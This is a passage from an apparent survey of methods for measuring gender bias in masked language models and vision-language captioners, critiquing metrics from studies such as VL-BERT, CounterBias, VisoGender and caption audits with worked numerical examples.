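Seshadri and colleagues conclude that a single template isn't reliable. The reason may be that the result depends more on the template than on the traits. In every row of the table, positive and negative traits give similar percentages, while changing the wording moves both, sometimes by 60 points or more. If "[MASK] was [MASK]" makes "she" unusually likely, almost any trait will appear to favour "he" by comparison. Percentages exaggerate this effect because they count a trait that slightly favours one pronoun the same as a trait that strongly favours it.

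### Hiding the object or hiding the gender

For a model whose probabilities all fit together, it wouldn't matter which word the auditor hid. Probability theory gives

P("woman", given "umbrella") / P("woman") = P("umbrella", given "woman") / P("umbrella")

The left side is the ratio in Kurita and colleagues' score, and the right side is its counterpart when the object is the hidden word. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Unmasked?* that masked language models often break this rule because their predictions for different gaps are inconsistent. The two designs can therefore give different results for the same model and the same pair of words.

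A practical advantage of hiding the object is that a general preference for "man" over "woman" as an answer can't affect the result, because the test compares the probability of one word, "umbrella", in two settings. Hiding the gender compares two different words, so it needs a baseline, which brings the difficulties just described.

The photograph is another reason to hide the object. The masked umbrella caption has no right answer when a model receives only text, but if the model also receives a clear photograph of a woman, "woman" is correct. A high probability for that word may then reflect good recognition rather than a link between women and umbrellas. Hiding the object lets the auditor keep the object constant and vary the person.

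However, the result only shows how the gender in a caption affects which objects a model expects. A model that expects fewer briefcases when the caption mentions a woman might still correctly name the gender of everyone with a briefcase. To learn which gender a captioner would infer from an umbrella, an auditor has to hide the gender.

### Purses and briefcases in VL-BERT

Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, adapted Kurita and colleagues' score to VL-BERT and hid the object. For an object E and a person of gender g, the association is

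S(E, g) = ln [P(E | g) / P(E | neutral)]

They used three versions of the score, each with its own neutral comparison:

| Version | Input with gender | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | VL-BERT with "The man is drinking [MASK]" and no image | Text-only BERT with the same sentence |
| Language context | The same sentence with an image | The same image with "person" instead of "man" |
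| Visual context | "The person is drinking [MASK]" with images of men | The same sentence without an image |

The bias score for an object is the female association minus the male one:

B(E) = S(E, female) − S(E, male)

A positive value means a lean toward women. The following example uses made-up probabilities for "umbrella":

| Version | P with a woman | P with a man | P neutral | S, female | S, male | B |
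|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language context | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 1.10 |
| Visual context | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.97 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Pre-training | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 (woman), 0.01 (man) | 1.10 | 1.61 | −0.51 |

In the language row, "umbrella" is three times as likely with "woman" as with "man", so B is ln 3, or 1.10. The neutral probability cancels out, so B would be the same if that probability were 0.02 instead of 0.20. It also cancels out in the visual row, so both versions avoid the problem with baselines, at least for B.

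In the pre-training row, BERT's probabilities don't cancel, because they differ by gender. VL-BERT still leans slightly toward women (0.06 against 0.05), but by a smaller ratio than BERT (0.02 against 0.01). The negative score therefore means that training on images and captions moved "umbrella" toward men. An object can have a negative score and still be more associated with women.

Srinivasan and Bisk studied six objects in three pairs: apron and suit, purse and briefcase, wine and beer. They collected 12 photographs for each object, six with men and six with women. VL-BERT gave "purse" a much higher probability with "woman" in the caption than with "person", and a much lower one with "man". The probabilities of "apron", "briefcase" and "beer" also clearly depended on the gender word. When only the gender of the person in the photograph differed, "purse" and "apron" were more likely with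 women, and "briefcase" and "beer" with men. "Suit" and "wine" showed little difference in either test. Compared with BERT, the pre-training scores moved toward men overall. "Purse", for instance, became more likely with "man" and less likely with "woman".

Srinivasan and Bisk report that VL-BERT named the wrong bag for some photographs. For one that evidently showed a purse, it gave "briefcase" a probability of 0.4944 and "purse" 0.0018. For another, it gave "purse" a slightly higher probability (0.084) than "briefcase" (0.067). They conclude that in both cases the gender stereotype overrode the object in the image.

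The first case is a clear error, since the wrong word was about 275 times as likely as the right one. The second is close to a tie, and VL-BERT gave 85% of the probability to other words. Neither example proves that gender caused the error. A purse can look like a briefcase because of its shape or the angle of the photograph, and VL-BERT might have made the same mistake with a woman carrying it. To rule this out, an auditor would have to change the person's gender and keep the bag the same. Comparing the six photographs per gender doesn't rule it out, because they also differ in background, clothing and pose.

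Srinivasan and Bisk ran a larger test on 40 objects, selected from 50 because a majority of ten people considered them stereotypically male or female. VL-BERT's associations matched the stereotype for most of the 40, and most had shifted toward men compared with BERT's. "Cat", for example, kept its female association, but it was weaker than in BERT.

This test used captions without images, so it doesn't extend the finding about photographs. It also gave VL-BERT an unusual kind of input, since the model was trained on images and text together. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) tests newer models with full images, text alone and a blank image. On one of its measures, a blank image made every model favour men, which reversed the direction of bias for four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini. Omitting the image and supplying a blank one are therefore different baselines, and neither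 is necessarily neutral.

### Changing only the gender

In *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022) present CounterBias, a method with which they try to vary the person's gender while keeping everything else in the photograph fixed. (This is Yi Zhang; a different Zhang wrote the earlier study of professions in word2vec.) In photographs of people shopping, they first found that backgrounds and other objects could affect the probability of "shopping" more than the person's gender did. This is a serious problem for any comparison based on six photographs of men and six of women.

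Their solution is to compare each photograph with an altered copy of itself. They change the image slightly, in a way fitted to the model under test, so that this model's own gender prediction moves toward the other gender while the rest of the scene stays the same. In the caption, they just replace "woman" with "man" or the reverse. The score for a hidden activity or occupation T and the original gender G is

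bias(T, G) = [P(T) after − P(T) before] / [P(G) after − P(G) before]

The bottom line is the change in the probability of the original gender. For an image, the model estimates this probability. For a caption, it is 1 before the swap and 0 after, and for both together Zhang and colleagues take the average of the two. Suppose a photograph shows a woman shopping, the caption is "The woman is [MASK]", and the model gives "shopping" a probability of 0.60. With made-up numbers, the three versions of the score are:

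| What changes | P("shopping") after | Change in P("shopping") | Change in P("woman") | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.52 | −0.08 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Caption only | 0.57 | −0.03 | −1.00 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.42 | −0.18 | −0.90 | 0.20 |

A positive score means that the model links the activity with the original gender, here "woman". Before averaging over photographs, Zhang and colleagues adjust the signs so that a positive score always means a link with men.

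They also built a dataset for the test, called VL-Bias. It has about 24,000 image-text pairs, 13,000 for 52 activities and 11,000 for 13 occupations, with captions from four templates. They tested three models. ALBEF and TCL process the image and the text separately before combining them, while ViLT processes them together from the start. The scores below are averages over the four templates, in percent:

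| Model | Activities: both | Image | Caption | Occupations: both | Image | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 10.56 | 7.93 | 4.68 | 13.12 | 9.04 | 3.15 |
| TCL | 7.74 | 6.10 | 3.55 | 11.75 | 8.79 | 4.84 |
| ViLT | 10.99 | 10.37 | 2.17 | 14.31 | 16.84 | 4.02 |

(TCL's 4.84 is probably a misprint for 4.38, the average of its four template scores.)

ALBEF's score of 10.56 is the average change in an activity's probability for a complete switch of gender. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as the average change when the gender changes, but the model's gender estimate usually moves by less than a complete switch, so the actual change in probability is smaller. The table also averages absolute values, so random variation raises the scores instead of canceling out, and a model without any gender bias would still score above zero.

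### Small denominators

All three models have higher scores for images than for captions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that images contain more information and so let a model learn more statistical regularities. But dividing by the change in gender probability could produce much of the difference. A caption swap always changes that probability by 1, while an altered image changes it by less, and dividing by a smaller number gives a higher score. In the shopping example, if the altered image had changed the probability of "woman" only from 0.55 to 0.45, the same drop of 0.08 for "shopping" would have given a score of 0.80 instead of 0.10. Reporting the two changes separately, or leaving out images for which the gender estimate barely changes, would show how much this matters.

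*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) rejects this kind of division. Its method covers part of a photograph, such as a tie, and measures how much the model's output changes. Older methods divide that change by the change in the concept. Tokas and colleagues object that this denominator depends on which example images the researcher picks, so the score can shift even when the model's behaviour hasn't. CounterBias gets its denominator from the audited model, but it has a similar weakness, because two models with the same change in "shopping" can receive different scores. *Hide and Seek* does still divide each concept's average effect by the standard deviation across images, so a small but consistent effect can rank above a large and variable one.

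Zhang and colleagues altered the images to affect the model's gender prediction, but the alteration could also disturb features that the model uses to recognise shopping. A useful control would be an equally large alteration that doesn't change the gender prediction. If this control lowered the probability of "shopping" by the same amount, gender would not be the cause.

### Stereotypes, templates and the comparison with BERT

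To find out whether the scores match human stereotypes, Zhang and colleagues asked 100 workers to label each activity as male, female or neutral. Nineteen of the 52 activities got the same gendered label from at least 90% of the workers. The models' scores mostly agreed with these labels. In ALBEF, the image and caption scores almost always agreed in direction, and both matched the stereotype for 84% of activities, presumably 16 of the 19. In ViLT, the two scores often had opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues think ALBEF is more consistent because its training explicitly aligns images with their captions.

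The best evidence for CounterBias is its agreement with human labels, which random variation or a badly chosen denominator would be unlikely to produce. The direction of a score is more trustworthy than its size, because dividing by a small number can inflate the score but doesn't reverse it as long as the gender estimate moves the right way.

The scores also depend on the template. With "The woman is [MASK]" and its male version, ALBEF has a higher activity score than ViLT when both image and caption change, 10.29 against 8.62. With "A woman who is [MASK]", ViLT is higher, 14.65 against 10.75. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and prefer to average the scores across templates. Averaging four templates is better than using one, but it can't establish which model is more biased when such a small change in wording reverses their order.

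In a final comparison, they removed the images and measured how much the gender word in a caption affects the log probability of the hidden word:

| Hidden words | ALBEF | TCL | ViLT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Occupations | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

If these are natural logarithms, swapping "man" and "woman" typically changes the probability of an activity by a factor of about 1.7 in ALBEF and 1.2 in BERT. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from images and text together generally strengthens the gender bias in a model's language. This fits Srinivasan and Bisk's finding that such training changes gender associations, although they measured the direction of the change and not its strength. The cause remains uncertain in both studies because vision-language models also learn from different text than BERT does, mostly captions, and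 captions alone might have the same effect. Training a text-only model on those captions would separate the effect of the captions from that of learning with images.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a version of ALBEF to make the same predictions before and after a change of gender. Its activity score fell from 13.02 to 6.97, while its ability to match images with captions stayed about the same. A lower score was to be expected, since the training reduced nearly the same difference that CounterBias measures. A separate test would be needed to establish whether the model also behaves more fairly in other tasks.

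### Hiding the gender when the model has the photograph

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023), Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues came closest to running the masked umbrella test in a vision-language model. They gave ALBEF and another model, LXMERT, photographs with human-written captions and masked every gendered word, including pronouns, because a remaining "her" would have revealed the answer. For example, "A woman walking her dog" became "A [MASK] walking [MASK] dog".

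They first added up the probabilities of all male words, all female words and all neutral words. The three totals were nearly equal, so they recorded the gender of the single most likely word instead. Like masked gender estimation, this method ignores how much more likely that word was than the others.

The clearest finding is that LXMERT often named a gender where the human captions did not, an error that tests with only "man" and "woman" can't detect. Of the 2,275 COCO validation images in the study, 725 had captions that mostly mentioned a man and 363 a woman. The other 1,187 counted as neutral because their captions mostly used words like "person" or had no majority for either gender. LXMERT chose a neutral word only about 20% of the time, rising to about 37% after one more round of training on captions with neutral words.

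Cabello and colleagues also used Wang and Russakovsky's measure to calculate bias amplification from object to gender. Each model's average was within 0.08 of zero, so the models roughly reproduced the skew of their data. Cabello and colleagues warn that such an average could hide strong amplification for some objects.

They then trained the models further for practical tasks, such as answering questions about images. Bias in the masked-word test did not predict bias in these tasks. For text-only BERT, the evidence that the test predicts bias in tasks is also weak. Kurita and colleagues describe their score as highly correlated with errors in working out whom a pronoun refers to, but the correlation they report is only 0.21. A masked-word test can reveal an association inside a model, but it's a poor predictor of how biased the model will be in use.

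### Masked prediction since 2025

The vision-language models in these studies are now several generations old. Most current models write text one word at a time and have no mask to fill, so researchers measure next-word probabilities instead. Some parts of the older designs remain in use. *GenderBias-VL* (2024), for example, reports separate scores for images, text and both together in models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL. Whether bias was stronger for images or text depended on the model. Qwen-VL's overall bias was 4.54 for images and 2.96 for text, while MiniGPT-v2's was 1.58 for images and 2.05 for text.

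Kurita and colleagues' score is still common in studies of text-only models. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) uses their method on BERT and three related models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) combines templates with measurements of BERT's internal representations, on the grounds that template scores alone can't show how gender cues in a sentence affect those representations.

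*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) addresses the problem of template wording with a statistical model that treats the templates and trait words as samples from the many a researcher could have chosen. The model gives more weight to sentences that are more natural according to the language model, and it estimates how much of the variation in scores gender explains. The paper uses this method to repeat two earlier studies. The bias score was 0.41 for occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women in one study, and 0.40 for a set of 104 nouns in the other. But gender explained 13% of the variation for the occupations and only 6% for the nouns. The same analysis would suit VL-Bias, where the choice among four templates can reverse the ranking of two models.

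A new type of model, the diffusion language model, also uses masked prediction. It starts with a text made entirely of masks and fills them in over several steps. Che and colleagues studied two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, by asking for short stories about people in 60 occupations. They measured the probabilities of male and female pronouns while the text was still fully masked. For a story about a manager, LLaDA put 66% of this probability on female pronouns, but with its default settings, only 21% of the finished stories had a female manager.

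The difference comes from how LLaDA decides which words to keep. At each step, it draws a word for every gap but keeps only the draws with the highest probabilities. Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4. A drawn "she" is less likely to be kept than a drawn "he", so the gap often stays open and LLaDA draws again. Che and colleagues estimate that this effect alone reduces a 40% option's chance of being chosen to 22%. It does not fully explain the manager result, because "woman" started as the more likely option. Che and colleagues found that filling in the most certain words first also tends to produce a context that favours men before the first pronoun appears. For occupations with balanced starting probabilities, the share of male characters was 55% when LLaDA filled one gap per step and 80% when it filled four.

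This is a problem for every test that uses the probability of a masked word to measure what a model will write. The starting probabilities closely matched the stories when Che and colleagues used a sampling method that follows the model's probabilities exactly, but the default method did not follow them. An audit of such a model has to report both the probabilities and the finished text, along with the settings used to generate the text.

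Che and colleagues tested only text, but some diffusion models also accept images. *LLaDA-V* (2025) describes one built on LLaDA. *LaViDa* (2025) describes versions built on LLaDA and on Dream, and warns that they may inherit the biases of both. A researcher could use one such model to test the umbrella photograph, hiding "umbrella" in one run and "woman" in another, and then compare the probabilities the model gives the hidden words with the captions it writes.

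## Pronoun probabilities in current vision-language models

Most current vision-language models predict the next word instead of filling a mask. An auditor can still compare the probabilities of two gender words, but only at the end of the text, because the model receives nothing after that point.

The umbrella caption doesn't suit this test, so auditors use sentences in which the useful words come before the pronoun. They give the model a photograph of a doctor and the words "The doctor and", which could continue with "her stethoscope" or "his patient". They compare the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word and record the more probable one as the model's answer.

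The test has correct answers because the model receives the photograph. Like masked gender estimation, it doesn't measure how much more probable one pronoun is than the other, or how probable either is compared with other words. After "The doctor and", a model might give "a" a probability of 0.30, "the" 0.20, "his" 0.004 and "her" 0.003. The test would record "his", although the model would rarely write either pronoun.

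### VisoGender

Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, collected 690 photographs of people in 23 occupations for tests of this kind:

| Photographs | Example sentence | Images per occupation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | The doctor and her stethoscope | 5 men, 5 women | 230 |
| Two people of the same gender | The doctor and her patient | 5 pairs of men, 5 pairs of women | 230 |
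| Two people of different genders | The doctor and her patient | 5 with a male doctor, 5 with a female doctor | 230 |

The researchers labelled each person's gender by appearance and balanced the labels within every occupation. They dropped occupations for which they couldn't find enough photographs. Plumbers are missing, for example, because there were too few usable images of a female plumber with a male client. The dataset therefore probably lacks some of the most strongly stereotyped occupations.

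Hall and colleagues defined two kinds of measure. The resolution measure is the share of correct pronouns for men minus the share for women, so a positive value means that the model does better on men. The retrieval measures use a neutral sentence such as "the doctor and their patient", and the model ranks photographs of doctors by how well they match it. No ranking is correct here, but a model without a gender preference should put men and women near the top equally often. One retrieval measure is

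Bias@K = (men in the top K − women in the top K) / K

If the top five photographs show three men and two women, Bias@5 is 0.2.

The scoring depends on the type of model. A captioner receives the photograph and the text "The doctor and", and the auditor compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. An encoder such as CLIP computes how well a complete sentence matches an image instead of predicting words, so the auditor compares the match for "The doctor and his patient" with the match for "The doctor and her patient". This means CLIP receives the word "patient", while the captioner doesn't. The retrieval test works only with encoders.

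The results from 2023 are now mainly useful for what they reveal about the test. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the accuracy on men minus the accuracy on women:

| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.92 / −0.14 | 0.79 / −0.18 | 0.36 / −0.35 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.92 / −0.09 | 0.93 / 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.09 |
| GIT | 0.96 / −0.07 | 0.97 / −0.07 | 0.48 / −0.47 |

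CLIP did better on women in all three columns but ranked men higher in the retrieval test. Its Bias@10 was 0.16, meaning about 58% of the top ten were men. When Hall and colleagues assigned the gender labels at random, Bias@10 averaged zero with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so CLIP's score is unlikely to be due to chance.

An average over occupations can also hide stereotypes, just as an average cosine can. Suppose a model always chooses "his" for engineers and "her" for nurses, whatever the photograph shows. With equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, it would get half the men and half the women wrong, so the difference would be zero. Hall and colleagues therefore also looked at individual occupations. They report that BLIP-2 tended to do better on men in occupations where more men work in the United States, but in their appendix they found no significant correlation for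 the underlying accuracies.

### Finding the right person

CLIP's accuracy on photographs of a man and a woman was 0.36, below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it often matched the pronoun to the wrong person. Darur, Gouravarapu and colleagues, in *Improving Bias Metrics in Vision-Language Models by Addressing Inherent Model Disabilities*, looked for the cause by checking which parts of these photographs best matched a single word. For both "man" and "woman", CLIP's match was stronger on the right person in 94% of the photographs. For an occupation such as "doctor", it was stronger on the right person in 77% of cases when that person was a man and 63% when it was a woman. CLIP could often pick out the woman and the doctor separately, but it did much worse on a sentence that required both.

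Darur and colleagues then added the person's position to the sentence, as in "The doctor on the left and her patient". CLIP's accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.48, and its difference between men and women shrank from −0.37 to −0.20. They conclude that the original test overestimated CLIP's bias because it also measured poor spatial reasoning.

For BLIP-2, the same hint changed the difference from −0.28 to 0.28. This is less clearly a correction, since accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.56. The results for one version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, contain a sign error. The paper gives a difference of −0.32 with the hint, but the accuracies beside it are 0.63 for men and 0.31 for women, so the difference should be +0.32. The hint therefore reversed that model's lean toward women, which Darur and colleagues describe as growing.

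BLIP-2's result without the hint is also puzzling, because Hall and colleagues found a difference of 0.09 on these photographs and Darur and colleagues found −0.28, with almost the same average accuracy. One possible reason is that Hall and colleagues compared next-word probabilities, while Darur and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences. They may also have used different versions of BLIP-2. Either way, the measured bias can change direction even when the model's name and the dataset are the same.

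### The error-rate gap in six newer models

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, applied the pronoun test to six newer models and compared it with two other tasks. The models range from Qwen-VL (2023) to Qwen3-VL (2025). All have publicly available weights, so the study doesn't cover the large commercial models.

The study uses four datasets. VisoGender supplies the pronoun test. For captioning, the models describe photographs of one person from COCO and from Densely Captioned Images (DCI), a collection with detailed human descriptions. For visual question answering, they answer questions from a dataset called VisualCoT. On every dataset, the main measure is

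error-rate gap = error rate on images of men − error rate on images of women

A negative gap means more errors on women, which Xiang and colleagues call male bias, and a positive gap means more errors on men. VisoGender uses the opposite convention, where a positive number means the model does better on men.

The definition of an error depends on the task. In the pronoun test, an error is a wrong pronoun. In captioning, an error is a caption that names the wrong gender or both genders, while a caption that only mentions a "person" counts as correct. In question answering, an error is any wrong answer, whether or not it concerns gender, and another language model grades the answers.

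These are the gaps in percentage points when the prompt contains no examples. A dash means that the study did not test the model on that task:

| Model | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people | COCO captions | DCI captions | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.90 | −8.89 | −0.94 | 0.84 | – |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.54 | −45.36 | −0.09 | 0.84 | −0.31 |
| Idefics3 | −1.45 | −8.10 | −1.69 | −1.68 | – |
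| Phi-3.5-vision | 13.04 | 35.91 | −0.09 | 0.00 | 6.42 |
| InternVL3.5 | −4.35 | −3.36 | 0.00 | −0.84 | – |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.90 | 3.64 | 0.19 | −0.84 | 1.61 |

In the one-person photographs, MiniCPM chose the wrong pronoun for 27.54% of the women and none of the men, while Phi-3.5-vision did so for 13.04% of the men and none of the women. Yet on COCO captions both models have a gap of −0.09, or one more wrong caption for women than for men among 1,065 images of each.

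The pronoun test sets are small, with 138 one-person images and 256 two-person images left after Xiang and colleagues set some photographs aside as examples. The one-person set has 69 men and 69 women, so a single image moves the gap by 1.45 points. Idefics3's gap therefore amounts to one photograph and Qwen3-VL's to two. MiniCPM's gap amounts to 19 photographs, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way, and is too large to be due to sampling chance. Only three men and three women remain per occupation, too few to tell whether the errors are tied to particular jobs. The two-person results combine photographs of same-gender and different-gender pairs, so some of those errors may come from difficulty finding the right person.

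### Examples that show one gender

A user can put a few solved examples in the prompt before the actual task, and the model tends to follow their pattern without any further training. This is called in-context learning. In the pronoun test, each example is a photograph with a complete sentence, such as "The nurse and her patient". Xiang and colleagues used two to eight examples, which showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. They repeated each test five times with different examples. The table gives the average gaps for one-person photographs:

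| Model | No examples | Eight men | Eight women | Four of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −2.90 | −5.80 | 2.32 | −0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.54 | −8.70 | 27.25 | −1.74 |
| Idefics3 | −1.45 | −26.67 | 28.99 | 6.38 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 13.04 | −2.32 | 58.84 | 17.39 |
| InternVL3.5 | −4.35 | −7.54 | 13.04 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.90 | −3.77 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the examples shift a model toward the gender they show. The most striking case is MiniCPM, whose gap went from −27.5 to +27.2 with eight female examples. The exact size of that reversal is uncertain because the five runs had a standard deviation of 15.45 points. On two-person photographs, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight male examples and for 9.7% after eight female ones.

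Adding examples doesn't always shift the gap in the expected direction. Eight male examples should have made MiniCPM's gap more negative, but it shrank from −27.54 with no examples to −8.70. Comparing male examples with female examples is fairer because the model has examples to follow in both cases. On that comparison, all six models shift in the expected direction.

MiniCPM's results suggest that its large initial gap came partly from an unfamiliar kind of prompt. With one male and one female example, its errors on women fell from 27.54% to 2.32%, while its errors on men rose from 0% to 3.77%. On two-person photographs, the same number of examples moved the gap from −45.36 to +16.21. A fixed preference for "his" should not have reversed after two balanced examples. The order of the examples may also matter, since the balanced sets always start with a man and end with a woman, and Xiang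 and colleagues did not try the reverse.

The simplest explanation for the shifts is that the model copies the pronoun in its examples. Eight sentences with "her" make another "her" more likely, regardless of what the photograph shows or what the model associates with the occupation. Xiang and colleagues emphasise that single-gender examples mostly harm performance on the other gender. Some of this asymmetry arises because a model that already makes almost no errors on women has little room to improve on them, while a shift toward "her" will add errors on men.

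### Captions and question answering

Examples had a smaller effect on captions. The effect was clearest for Phi-3.5-vision, whose COCO results also include two standard measures of caption quality. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, and CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well the caption matches the image.

| Examples | Captions naming a gender | Errors on men | Errors on women | Gap | BLEU-4 | CLIPScore |
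|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 0.00% | 0.09% | −0.09 | 18.86 | 33.13 |
| Eight men | 88.7% | 0.38% | 2.25% | −1.88 | 35.77 | 32.00 |
| Eight women | 91.9% | 2.93% | 0.79% | 2.14 | 36.41 | 31.73 |
| Four of each | 90.1% | 0.88% | 1.63% | −0.75 | 36.50 | 32.02 |

The gap changes sign between the rows for eight men and eight women, while both quality scores barely change. Most of the change comes from fewer errors for women and more for men, and a score averaged over all captions doesn't depend on whose captions are wrong. Errors are also rare, and each usually changes one word in a caption of about ten. Xiang and colleagues also calculated the quality scores separately for men and women, but the differences stayed near zero and showed no pattern. BLEU-4 did almost double when they added examples, probably because the captions became half as long and closer in style to the human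 ones.

On DCI, Phi-3.5-vision's gap was −5.55 after eight male examples and +9.08 after eight female ones, though that test has only 238 images. Qwen3-VL's captions hardly changed with the gender of the examples on either dataset.

Many systems choose examples automatically by finding photographs or captions similar to the new image. Xiang and colleagues tried two such methods on COCO, where the pool of examples had 538 men and 267 women. With eight examples, Phi-3.5-vision's gap was −2.25 with one method and −2.35 with the other. Both are slightly more negative than the gap with examples of only men, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. A balanced pool reduced the gaps to −1.50 and −1.31, respectively. Some gap remained because the most similar photographs in a balanced pool can still be mostly of men.

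Xiang and colleagues also replaced the example photographs with computer-generated ones while keeping the captions the same, which they recommend as a way to reduce bias. Among captions that named a gender, this reduced Phi-3.5-vision's gap after eight female examples from 2.53 points to 1.63 with one image generator and to 1.94 with another. Most of the other reductions were below 0.4 points, or about four captions in a thousand, and a few gaps grew.

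In question answering, the gender of the examples made almost no difference. The test questions, such as "Is this person sitting or standing?", and their answers contain no gender words. Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples affect gender bias only when the output contains gendered language. This fits the copying explanation, because an answer like "sitting" has no place for a copied "his" or "her". But the study tested only three models on one dataset, and it excluded "who" questions, whose answers might well mention gender.

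The question-answering gaps are hard to interpret. Without examples, MiniCPM got about 99% of the answers wrong for both genders, so its small gap of −0.31 is not evidence of fairness. With two examples, its error rate fell to about 42%. Phi-3.5-vision made more errors on images of men regardless of the examples, by 4.7 to 7.3 points. The images of men and women come with different questions, so the questions about men may be harder.

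### Forced pronouns and free captions

In a pronoun test, a model has to choose between "his" and "her", whereas in a caption it can write "person". Suppose a photograph shows a woman under an umbrella, and the model gives "person" a probability of 0.55, "man" 0.25 and "woman" 0.20 after the word "a". If it always writes the most probable word, its caption mentions a person and counts as correct. If we compare only "man" and "woman", the model counts as wrong because it gives "man" the higher probability. Both results describe the model accurately, but only the caption reflects what a user would read.

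Without examples, Phi-3.5-vision named a gender in 21% of its COCO captions and made one error in 2,130. After eight balanced examples, all containing a gender word, it named a gender in 90% of captions for the same photographs and got about 27 wrong. Its near-perfect record without examples was therefore partly due to leaving gender out, perhaps in the more difficult cases.

The same explanation doesn't work for MiniCPM. When prompted without examples, it named a gender in 91% of its COCO captions, and only 11 of the 2,130 captions were wrong. It could evidently recognise most of the women in the COCO photographs, so its many wrong pronouns probably have more to do with the words "The doctor and", the occupations or the VisoGender photographs. To find out which, a researcher could have MiniCPM write free captions for the VisoGender images and compare its probabilities for "man" and "woman"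 on the COCO images.

Masked gender estimation also forces the model to choose between male and female words, so a high ratio toward men doesn't show how often a captioner would call a woman a man when it might have written "person" instead. Adding a neutral option helps only if the model would use it in that sentence. When Hall and colleagues added "their" to the pronouns, CLIP chose it for 17% of images and BLIP-2 for 1%.

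Free captions have the opposite weakness, because a model that always wrote "person" would have an error-rate gap of zero. The gap also doesn't measure whether a model mentions gender more often for women or for men. On DCI without examples, Idefics3 named a gender in 45% of its captions for women and 18% of those for men. This difference may reflect a tendency to treat men as the default "person".

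## Audits of the captions models write

An auditor without access to a captioner's probabilities can check its finished captions against the photographs. In 2018, Burns and colleagues did this with two measures. The gender error rate is the share of captions that name the wrong gender, with "person" again counted as correct. The gender ratio is the number of captions with female words divided by the number with male words, and it should be close to the ratio in the human captions.

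### Wrong gender words

Burns and colleagues tested a standard captioner and several attempts to improve it on COCO photographs. One version multiplied the training penalty by ten wherever the human caption had "man" or "woman". Another, called Equalizer, learned to give the two words equal probability when the person was covered, and to clearly favour the right one when the person was visible. These are the results in percent:

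| Captioner | Women: correct | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: correct | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3 | 34.1 | 19.6 | 75.1 | 4.2 | 20.7 |
| Higher penalty | 60.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 87.8 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Equalizer | 57.4 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 36.4 |

The standard captioner's overall error rate was only 12.8%, because most of the photographs show men. Its error-rate gap was −29.9 points, and Equalizer narrowed this gap to −8.4 points. About half of the improvement on women came from captioning more of them correctly, and half from writing a neutral word more often.

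The ratio of women to men is a weaker measure than the error rate because, as with masked gender estimation, errors can cancel out. It can also move further from the human ratio while the error rate improves. On photographs with umbrellas, Equalizer cut the error rate from 30% to 18%, but its ratio differed from the human ratio by 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the standard captioner. Equalizer may have replaced "man" with "person" especially often. For example, if 30 captions mention women and 10 mention men, changing five of the "man" captions to "person" doubles the ratio from 3 to 6 without making any caption wrong.

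Neither measure shows whether the captioner based a correct gender word on the person. To test this, Burns and colleagues covered one small square of the photograph at a time and recorded how much the probability of the gender word fell. The captioner passed if the largest drop came from a square on the person. The standard captioner passed 42.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a randomly chosen point. On photographs of men, Equalizer raised the pass rate from 40.4% to 51.1%. Another method of mapping the important parts of the image gave lower rates, 34.3% and 45.2%, but almost the same improvement. When the captioners relied on an object instead of the person, it was more often an umbrella, bench or suitcase for women and a truck, couch or pizza for men.

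In another test, Burns and colleagues filled in the person's outline with a uniform colour before captioning the photographs. Equalizer's captions mentioned 1.98 men for every woman, and the standard captioner's more than 3.45. Burns and colleagues consider a ratio of 1 ideal because the altered photographs no longer show the person's gender. But about three in four of the hidden people were men, so a captioner that inferred gender accurately from the surroundings would have a ratio of about 3 and score worse than a more cautious one with a ratio near 1.

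### Test photographs that break the pattern

Tang and colleagues rearranged COCO in two ways to expose captioners that infer gender from objects. COCO-GB V1 is the balanced test set of 500 women and 500 men described earlier. Its average co-occurrence ratio toward men is 0.52, down from 0.65. COCO-GB V2 takes the objects most skewed toward one gender and moves their unusual pairings, such as women with skateboards, into the test set. This tests a captioner on combinations that are rare in its training data.

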